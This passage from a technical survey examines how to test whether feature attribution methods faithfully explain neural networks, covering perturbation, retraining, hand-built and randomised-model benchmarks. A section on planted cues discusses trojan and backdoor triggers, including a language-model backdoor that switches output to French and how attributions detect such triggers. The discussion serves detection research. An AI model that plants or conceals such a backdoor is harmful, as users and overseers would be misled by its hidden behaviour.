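When features interact, the choice of u determines which attributions have the lowest infidelity. For AND at (1, 1), if u removes one feature at a time, the occlusion scores (1, 1) have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley scores (0.5, 0.5) have an infidelity of 0.25. If removing both features at once is as likely as either single removal, the figures become 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for Shapley, and the scores (2/3, 2/3), which minimise infidelity for this u, have 0.11. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that every measure of this form has an attribution method that minimises it and therefore wins by definition. A good result may mean only that the method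 and the test alter the input in the same way.

### Altered inputs are off-distribution

If greying out pixels makes an image off-distribution, the output may fall because of the grey pixels rather than the lost evidence. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show examples where deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changed the classifier's answer, even though most of the content was still visible.

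People usually want to know which pixels mattered in the original photograph, and the network's response to a copy with pixels greyed out is poor evidence of that. The response is relevant, though, to someone who wants to know how the network behaves on all possible inputs. Researchers have tried to repair the tests by retraining the network on altered inputs, making the alterations look more natural, and comparing each attribution with random ones.

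### ROAR and ROAD

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes attributions for every image in the dataset and replaces the top-scoring share of pixels in each image with a fixed value. The experimenter then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy on altered test images. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. Because the new network has trained on images with missing pixels, the altered test images are not off-distribution for it. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

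But the attributions describe the original network, not the retrained one. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels carried information about the label that the remaining pixels lack, which depends on the data as much as on the original network. Suppose again that half the inputs to the two-feature network are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and that the label equals x₁. After x₁, which P ranks highest, is removed, a retrained network can still predict every label from x₂. P therefore gets the worst possible score, even though it is correct about the original network.

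Even the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task where the network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR removes it, and the retrained network can give the answer by checking which side has the hole. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Writing I(A; B) for how much knowing A tells us about B, they split up the information that the retrained network can use:

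$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask. The last term would offset I(C; M), but it is zero if every missing pixel has the same fixed value, because one can then read the mask off the altered image.

Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal about the class by training a network on masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images. A method whose masks reveal the class will score badly when the test removes the pixels it ranks highest and well when the test keeps them. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed value, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image ranked worst of four related methods when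 the test removed the most relevant pixels first, and best when it removed the least relevant first.

Rong and colleagues' fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes missing pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for their values together. With these fills, retraining made little difference to the ranking of eight attribution methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84, up from 0.15 with fixed fills, so the team dropped the retraining. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. With retraining, the rank correlation between the two removal orders also rose, from −0.01 to 0.61.

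ROAD works because neighbouring pixels are very similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours in CIFAR-10. For the same reason, the fill restores much of the removed information, especially where the missing pixels are isolated. A method that marks scattered pixels as important could therefore look worse than one that marks a solid block, even if the network relied on both sets equally.

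### Generated fills

Cohen and colleagues fill the gaps with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They find the classifier's second-ranked class for a picture, cover the 10% to 50% of the picture that the attribution scores highest, and use Stable Diffusion to repaint the covered part as that class. The attribution gets credit only if the classifier's answer changes to that class. In the older tests, any change of answer counts, including a change to "jigsaw puzzle" caused by the holes.

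One study compared tests by putting each test's results on a scale from 0 to 1 and measuring how far the average attribution method's result was from that of a map of random scores. A test that responds mainly to damage to the input will give the two similar results.

| Way of altering the image | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
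| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

These three classifiers are convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the picture into patches, repainting scored 0.57 and mean colour 0.54, so the extra computation gained almost nothing. The choice of test also changed which attribution method ranked first. SmoothGrad ranked first on the older tests for all three convolutional networks, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, did so with repainting.

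The generator may partly explain that change of winner. Stable Diffusion cannot sensibly fill isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues first reduce every map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which suits the coarse maps of Grad-CAM better than the scattered ones of SmoothGrad. A generator may also be able to paint a convincing dog in any large enough hole, whether or not the classifier had relied on the pixels there. The test weights each success by how well the attribution method's map of the repainted image fits the repainted region, so the result partly depends on the method being tested. Running the generator is slow, and for the ImageNet classifiers the test covers only the 661 to 704 of 1,000 classes that the generator can draw recognisably.

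Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between attribution maps when their test and an older one disagreed. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test ranked first. This is evidence of plausibility, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such evidence cannot support a claim about faithfulness.

### Keeping features instead of removing them

The poor results that Hooker and colleagues reported remained puzzling because some of the methods that did badly had strong theoretical support. In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that negative attributions caused much of the problem. ROAR removes features from the highest attribution down, so it removes those with large negative attributions last, even though they can be highly informative. Suppose a classifier starts with equal scores for "kite"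 (the bird) and "eagle", and a patch of feathers adds 1 to the kite score and 2 to the eagle score. A softmax makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the probability of "kite" falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The feathers get a negative attribution for "kite" even though they are evidence for it. ROAR leaves them in the picture, and the retrained network learns to recognise kites by them.

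Removing features in order of absolute score avoids this, but redundant features can still reveal the label. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-scoring features, remove the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which starts from the original weights and makes small adjustments. The version that needs the least compute, KAFT-C, fine-tunes only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it is 100 times faster than retraining from scratch.

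Cai and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, removing 90% of the features. Under ROAR, which removes the top features, all three methods did worse than random removal, as Hooker and colleagues had found. When the test kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients did best on every dataset. Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation of their repair to the test, because they had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to do best.

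Three problems weaken the argument. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the gradient can be better for some questions, so theory does not establish Integrated Gradients as the better method. The test also replaces missing features with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours that method. Finally, the methods did not rank in the expected order on Swin-T, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Each method was scored by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top features and one for removing them. Integrated Gradients scored 3.31, close to random, while a version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30.05.

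Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path, as they do for f = (x₁ − x₂)². At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features, although changing either one would change the output. This could be a real weakness of the method, but the test was validated by showing that Integrated Gradients does well on it, so a poor score is not independent evidence against the method. Filling removed features with a fixed baseline also allows the leak that Rong and colleagues found, in which the mask itself reveals the class. When the test keeps the top features, this leak raises the score.

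Fine-tuning only the last layer, as KAFT-C does, adds another problem because it can reward a feature that the encoder represents but the original network never used for its output. This can happen in the two-feature network when half the inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Q keeps x₂ and sets x₁ to 0, so the latent representations are (0, 0) for one class and (0, 10) for the other. The original head ignores h₂, but a fine-tuned head can learn to use it and get every answer right. P also gets a perfect result, so the test cannot distinguish P from Q.

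### Removing words from text

Language models make the choice of alteration harder still, since deleting most of a sentence leaves a string of words that nobody would write. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each attribution with random selections of the same number of words, altered in the same way. They keep the top 20% of the words and compute how much of the original prediction survives:

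$$\mathrm{Retention}=\frac{s(x_r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

Here s(x) is the score for the full text, s(x_r) the score when only the top words remain, and s(∅) the score for an empty input. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72 and an empty input gives 0.50, retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They repeat the calculation with 50 random selections of words. The win rate is the share of those selections that the attribution beats, so chance would give 50%.

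Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks and on sentiment tasks in six other languages. They removed words from the input in two ways, by deleting them or by replacing them with passages from other examples in the dataset, and compared the results. The attributions were gradients and attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different words.

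The largest gap came from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's was about 83% with both. A researcher who used only deletion would have slightly preferred attention to the gradient, even though attention did worse than chance with replacement.

Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points for attention across 21 combinations of model and short-text task. For long film reviews, the gap usually went the other way. In Llama 3.2, for example, attention's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Masking, a third way of removing words, gave a win rate of only 12.9% for GPT-2 on a sentiment task where deletion gave 59.8%. Basu and Chakraborty left masking out of their main comparison because it made models like GPT-2 produce degenerate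 outputs.

Basu and Chakraborty present the random selections as a way to cancel the effects of off-distribution text. But the random selections cancel only the damage that affects them and the attribution equally, and a 44-point gap shows how much can remain. Replacement adds a confound, because the borrowed passages may express an opinion even after words that name the label are removed. Using 50 random selections also makes the test require about 50 times as much computation as a single score.

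The paper's claim that almost a third of the settings are "anti-faithful" needs some care. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 English settings with deletion, but two of those rates, 49.4% and 49.6%, are indistinguishable from chance without further evidence. Only two were below 40%, the cut-off for anti-faithful results in the paper's own chart. The comparison with a random baseline is still useful, because a raw sufficiency score would not show whether an attribution did better than chance.

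### Keeping the same number of words

Some newer scores avoid choosing a fixed number of words and instead keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1. Zhao and Aletras introduced such soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2023, and Zhao and Shan applied them to text-generating models in 2024. Let Δ be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after an alteration. Then

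$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{0}-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_{0}},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_{0}}$$

Δ₀ is the distance when every word is blank, Δ_keep is the distance when high-scoring words tend to be kept, and Δ_remove is the distance when they tend to be removed. A faithful attribution should have a high Soft-NS, unlike ERASER's sufficiency, which should be low.

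Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on sufficiency by giving every word a high score, because more words then stay in the input. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores left an average of 80 words, while value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each word inside the model, left 8. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own.

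Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

One method might score four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, while another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.6 words on average and the second keeps 0.96. With π = 0.24, the correction squares the first method's scores and leaves the second's unchanged, so the two sets of scores become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

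After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, as one would hope. Comprehensiveness improved less, and on each model random scores did as well as or better than three of the eight attribution methods. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about a half. Either the methods rank the most important words badly, or the models need so much context that a few words carry little information. The correction cannot show which explanation is right. Blanking words inside the model also still produces inputs unlike ordinary text. Because the scores are treated as probabilities, two methods that rank words identically can get different results if their scores are spread out differently.

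### Soundness

An insertion test can be passed for the wrong reason even when the number of features is controlled. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a picture of a bird that a classifier labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.99. The classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then searched for a mask that would raise the probability of "frog" and found one with an insertion score of about 0.71. The standard test would have accepted this mask as a good explanation of the label "frog", even though the picture contained no frog and the classifier had not detected one.

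They compare an attribution to a proof of the statement "the network gives this image label a". A proof system should be complete, so that it can prove true statements, and sound, so that it cannot prove false ones. Insertion checks only the former. (Completeness here has nothing to do with the axiom that scores add up.) Let f(x, a) be the probability that the network gives to label a on the full image, and g the insertion score of the attribution for that label. Leaving out the thresholds that deal with very small probabilities, their two scores are

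$$\text{completeness}=\min\left\{\frac{g}{f(x,a)},1\right\},\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\left\{\frac{f(x,a)}{g},1\right\}$$

Completeness and soundness should both be close to 1. In one example, the network labelled a picture with a desk in it "desk" with probability 0.67. One mask had an insertion score of 0.65, so its completeness was 0.97 and its soundness was 1. Another mask scored 0.43, so its completeness was 0.64. The frog mask fails on soundness because g is vastly larger than f. Gupta and colleagues take the worst result over all labels for each image, which requires an attribution for every label.

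The soundness score detects masks that exploit the network's response to grey pixels, but it can also penalise correct attributions. The network gave the desk picture a probability of 0.13 for "desktop computer". A mask that keeps only the computer removes the evidence for "desk", and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability of "desktop computer" should rise. The soundness score would penalise that rise. The extra labels also require more computation, and later tests have not always included them. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues evaluated attributions only for the classifier's first choice and listed this as a limitation.

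### AXE: prediction without perturbation

AXE, a method by Rawal and colleagues, tests whether the features an attribution ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output from other real examples, without altering any inputs. For each input, it takes the top n features, finds the k examples in the dataset that are closest on those features alone, and checks whether a majority vote of the model's outputs for those neighbours matches the model's output for the input. The AXE score is the share of inputs for which they match.

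In their illustration, the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 when the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. The points nearest to (2, 2) on the first feature all have output 1, while those nearest on the second feature are divided between 0 and 1. AXE therefore gives a higher score to the attribution that ranks the first feature higher. In a test that moves the first feature by small random amounts, the output doesn't change until the moves are large enough to cross zero, and by then many of the altered points fall outside the clusters.

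AXE also picks the correct attribution for the two-feature network at (1, 1) if all four inputs are equally common. Examples that share x₁ = 1 all have output 1, but those that share x₂ = 1 have outputs of 0 and 1. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, both features predict the output perfectly and AXE gives P and Q the same score. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it.

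This limits AXE's usefulness for its main proposed purpose, detecting explanations that hide discrimination. Rawal and colleagues used ten models that based their decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but were built so that LIME or SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless one. They compared attributions to the protected feature with attributions to a harmless feature. AXE rated the correct attributions higher in all ten cases. A test that perturbs the most important feature failed to do so in three, and one that perturbs the least important features failed in seven.

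The protected feature predicted these models' outputs almost perfectly, with AXE scores between 0.955 and 1, while the harmless features scored between 0.68 and 0.77. The difference could be much smaller or disappear in the credit example of Potyka and colleagues, where income closely tracks ethnicity. AXE also requires a meaningful measure of distance between examples, and Rawal and colleagues have tested it only on tabular data with yes-or-no outputs.

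## Tests on models whose correct attribution is known

Tests on ordinary models often fail to distinguish features that a network uses from features that only predict its output. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a network for which they know in advance which features matter. They can set its weights by hand, disconnect some inputs from an output, or plant a cue in the training data for the network to learn.

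### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network that names the commonest colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a nearly black background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour. Its basic part is a detector for a single whole number N:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

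For whole numbers, the first expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if x equals N. To detect a colour, the network adds the outputs of the detectors for its red, green and blue values, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. A pixel that matches all three values gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel with one wrong value gives 0. Later layers count the matches, and a softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

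The ground truth is 1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of the other three colours and 0 for the background. Let gⱼ be the correct value for pixel j, and aⱼ its attribution score, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|},\qquad \mathrm{Recall}=\frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{Precision}\cdot\mathrm{Recall}}{\mathrm{Precision}+\mathrm{Recall}}$$

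Precision is the share of the total score assigned to relevant pixels. Recall measures how fully the scores cover those pixels. In the two-feature network at (1, 1), the ground truth is (1, 0), so P has an F1 of 1 and Q an F1 of 0. The attribution (1, 0.5) has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. These formulas don't depend on sign, so the team also scored positive and negative attributions separately. They set the pass mark at an F1 of 0.5.

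| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Ignoring signs | Positive or negative scores alone |
| LIME | Regions drawn by the programs SAM or Quickshift | Regions drawn by the program Felzenszwalb |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Baseline equal to the true background colour | Black baseline |
| Grad-CAM, IBA (which masks hidden activations) and ExPerturb (which searches for the best mask on the image) | Positive scores, against a blurred ground truth | Not tested on negative scores |

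The true background colour is nearly black, with red, green and blue values of 20. But black activates extra channels that Zhang and colleagues added to the network, which respond to any colour other than the four targets and the background. These channels feed into the later layers at random, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and occlusion fail with an incorrect baseline. But turning a background pixel black changes this network's output, so a non-zero background score can be correct for a black baseline, even though the ground-truth score is 0.

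The ground truth also leaves out how much each pixel matters. Suppose three colours have 10, 9 and 2 pixels. Adding one pixel of the second colour lowers the winning colour's probability from 0.73 to 0.50, while adding one of the third lowers it by only 0.0003. The ground truth assigns −1 to each pixel of both colours, so a method that reported the true size of each effect would lose recall.

Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check perturbation tests. They ranked eight methods by F1 and again by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of their scores. All three tests filled missing pixels with black. The reported rank correlations with F1 were 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. Without the extra channels, they rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. However, correlations calculated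 from the ranks in the paper's appendix for the network with the extra channels are −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both sets of figures show poor agreement when the fill is off-distribution.

Agreement was much better for another hand-built network, which counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. Black is the true background for this network, and the rankings from adapted versions of the three tests had correlations of 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 with the F1 ranking. These correlations make the tests look somewhat better than they are, because the comparison included random and constant maps, which any sensible test should rank near the bottom.

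### Cutting inputs off from an output

Hand-set weights are impractical for a realistic image classifier, but one can still build the network so that part of the input cannot affect the output, which makes any attribution to that part wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with the dead strip in their VGG16. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) does it with a test called DiFull, which arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its class score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

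The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. If A⁺(p) is the positive attribution for pixel p, then

$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{correct cell}}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{whole grid}}A^+(p)}$$

A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method on two standard classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet152, using only photographs the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

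The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all scored close to 1. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, again because it averages gradients over the whole grid. RISE, which covers the image with random masks, did badly because it assigns relevance to any pixel left visible alongside the relevant ones.

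The gradient methods do well because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. Their good result does not show whether the attributions inside the correct cell are right, since a method that scattered random positive values over that cell would also score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method.

Cutting the connections still ensures that any attribution outside the correct cell is the method's error. In ordinary grids, all four photographs feed the same head, and most gradient methods place almost as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. The network might really be using the other photographs, for example when two breeds of dog share low-level features, so the attribution method may not be at fault.

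Even a near-perfect score can depend on how the network is written. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit back only through positive contributions. In the two-feature network at (1, 1), this gives x₁ all the credit. The network y = ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂) has the same outputs, but the rule sends all the credit to its first hidden unit, which receives 1 from x₁ and 10 from x₂. As a result, x₂ gets 10/11 of the credit for an output it does not affect. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting an image classifier in an equivalent form can also give high scores to pixels with no influence.

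### Training on a formal grammar

A network trained on a formal grammar learns its own weights, but the correct attributions are still known from the grammar. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones until the networks made no errors. They then tested interaction attributions, which score pairs of features instead of single ones.

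In their simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical. The strings use three different symbols and have up to 20 positions, and a corrupted string has one of its first two symbols changed. Neither symbol is informative without the other, so the correct answer is the pair. The test ranks the interactions for each symbol and scales the rank of the correct one from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest rank and random scores average about 0.5. These are some of the results for an LSTM, a network that reads a string one symbol at a time:

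| Method | Baseline of zeros | Baselines from well-formed strings | Baselines from corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Group ablation measures how much the output changes when both symbols in a pair are replaced, while Archipelago keeps the pair and replaces everything else. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs, and Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. Every method can find the correct pair, but only with suitable baselines. Group ablation succeeds with well-formed strings as baselines because replacing both of the first two symbols keeps them identical, while replacing only one usually makes them differ.

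Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the grammar. This holds for the identical-symbols language, where changing either symbol must change the answer, but not for their second language, properly nested round and square brackets. They corrupted those strings by changing one bracket to another, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A network could therefore reach 100% by counting brackets, without tracking how they nest. A string such as "([)]" would expose this shortcut, but changing one bracket in a well-formed string can never produce it.

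The results suggest that the LSTM did track nesting. When the baseline swapped round brackets for square ones and vice versa, group ablation and the Shapley interaction index both scored 1.000 for finding matching brackets. Changing the type of both brackets in a matching pair leaves a string properly nested, while doing the same to any other pair breaks the nesting, even if the counts still balance. With a baseline of zeros, the two methods scored only 0.684 and 0.555, respectively.

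### Planting a cue in the training data

An experimenter can plant a cue in any trained network, for example by adding a coloured square to most training photographs of dogs so that the network learns to answer "dog" when the square is present. A trojan, or backdoor, is a cue of this kind planted by an attacker. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) describes it as a hidden rule by which the model classifies clean inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. The ground truth is the area of the picture that contains the trigger.

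In 2023 Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images with trojan triggers. They measured the average absolute difference between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually did better than a simple edge detector, but all except occlusion, one of the oldest and simplest methods, nearly always did worse than a blank map.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the measure penalises faint scores spread over a large area. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the picture, and a map gives 1 to every trigger pixel and 0.1 to all the others. Its average error is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, higher than the blank map's 0.05. Yet a person would spot the trigger at once, and the map's F1 is 0.51, enough to pass in AttributionLab, while the blank map's F1 is zero.

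A more basic difficulty is that the trained network may ignore the planted cue. If an experimenter plants x₂ so that it always equals x₁, the two-feature network still classifies every input from x₁ alone. Treating x₂ as the ground truth would then give Q a perfect score and P a score of zero.

Zhang and colleagues produced a case like this by training a network on two pictures, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy both on the full pictures and on the edge objects alone, but only 50%, which is chance, on the central objects alone. An attribution that correctly highlighted only the edge object would therefore have lost marks against an answer key that included both objects.

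Experimenters can check that a network uses a trigger by adding it to clean images and counting how often the answer changes to the target class, but this does not show that the trigger is the only cue. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gradually shifted the latent representations of clean images towards those of the same images with a trigger. The network switched to the target class, usually between 30% and 70% of the way. Any other pattern that shifts the representation in the same direction should have the same effect, even if it looks nothing like the trigger.

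Triggers may also be unusually easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that planted structures that stand out from their surroundings, such as artificial lesions in medical images, can make attribution methods look better than they are, and it calls for cues that blend into the background. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) adds that most trojan tests use a trigger that determines the model's answer regardless of the rest of the image. Other backdoors warp the whole image or depend on its content, so a method's success on the common kind does not show that it can detect these.

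Some recent studies vary how strongly the network relies on the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the percentage of dog photographs in a training set that had a coloured patch, using 17 levels from 0% to 100%. It then computed attributions for pictures of ships with the patch added. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. This trend is better evidence than a single success, because a method that highlights every bright patch would not produce it.

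*Hide and Seek* (2026) applied the idea to methods that score human-named concepts instead of pixels. As a network comes to rely on a planted shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the method's scores for real concepts should fall too. Scores from TCAV, a well-known concept method, did not correlate significantly with clean-image accuracy on either of two image datasets (correlations of 0.27 and −0.42).

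We can know the trigger without knowing which parts of the network carry out the hidden rule. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a backdoor that switches the output to French. In the late layers, it found internal features that had high attribution scores, but intervening on them showed that they did not control the backdoor. These features scored high because they helped produce the French text.

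### Do the results carry over to ordinary networks?

Artificial models can have unusual properties that affect the methods being tested. For instance, the output of the number detector in AttributionLab rises from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N, then falls back to 0 at N + 1. Every pixel of a target colour therefore sits exactly on a peak, where the gradient is undefined because the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. Inputs to trained networks almost never fall on such a point.

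Jumelet and Zuidema found that results from the formal languages did not always carry over to RoBERTa, a much larger language model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They tested whether each word's strongest interaction was with its grammatical parent. A baseline of zeros, which had done poorly on the formal languages, gave some of the best results on English, including 0.746 for the Shapley interaction index. They call this mismatch the attribution generalisation problem and regard it as unsolved. RoBERTa may make little use of grammatical parents, so the English scores are an uncertain measure of faithfulness.

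Zhang and colleagues reply that one failure is enough to show a method is unfaithful for a class of models, because they call it faithful only if its faithfulness score reaches the pass mark on every model in that class. Passing on one model doesn't show that the method would pass on the others. Their reasoning is correct, but one failure refutes only the claim about every model. A method that fails on one peculiar network could still work on nearly all the networks people train.

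The cause of a failure helps predict whether it will recur. Grad-CAM's averaging step caused errors in networks with learned weights and can do so wherever the gradients differ enough across the grid, so there is good reason to distrust its maps for other networks. The failure of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline depended on channels that the experimenters had added, so one would have to test whether a particular trained network reacts to black in the same way.

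### Making the attribution part of the prediction

Instead of testing attributions after the fact, one can build a network that computes its output from them. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose PiNets, in which an encoder and a decoder produce a coefficient πᵢ(x) for each feature. The last step multiplies the coefficients by the features and adds up the results:

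$$y=a+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\pi_i(x)\,z_i$$

Here a is a constant and zᵢ is an interpretable feature, which may be the input xᵢ. The coefficients πᵢ serve as the attribution and directly determine the output, but each can depend on every input. For example, AND fits this form with π = (x₂, 0), π = (0, x₁) or π = (x₂/2, x₁/2). At (1, 1), these give the attributions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The first gives x₂ no credit, although removing x₂ changes the output from 1 to 0. The coefficients correctly describe the last step of the calculation but can still mislead someone about the whole network.

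The design of the decoder strongly affects the attribution maps. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in pictures of simple shapes, with 30 networks for each variant. With an unsuitable decoder, the networks were accurate but their attribution maps looked random. A better decoder produced maps that picked out the triangles.

The team compared PiNet's maps with Grad-CAM's after converting each map to black and white at the cut-off that best matched the true triangles. The basic PiNet matched Grad-CAM only with either a training penalty for maps that changed when the network was given just the highlighted parts, or averaging over ten networks. Without the tuned cut-off, even a simple PiNet tended to do better than Grad-CAM. These comparisons don't directly test faithfulness, because they measure how well a map outlines the triangles, and a network need not use the whole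 of each triangle.

The team also trained a PiNet to estimate flooded areas in satellite images, giving it only the total area of each type of surface. They compared its maps with those of an ordinary model trained on labels for every pixel. For water, the overlap between predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area, was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the ordinary model. The PiNet had less detailed labels, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from building in the attribution. The clearer drawbacks are that researchers must design a decoder for each task and train a new model, since a PiNet cannot explain a network that is already in use.

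## Tests that randomise the model or compare attribution methods

Hand-built networks and planted cues provide no answer key for a network that someone has already trained for another purpose. But anyone can damage such a network deliberately and see whether its attributions change. If an attribution reflects what the network learned, it should look different once random numbers have replaced the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. (A saliency map is an attribution for an image.)

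### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight test starts with the attribution map for a trained network. The experimenter gives the last layer new random weights and computes the map again, then randomises the layer before it as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

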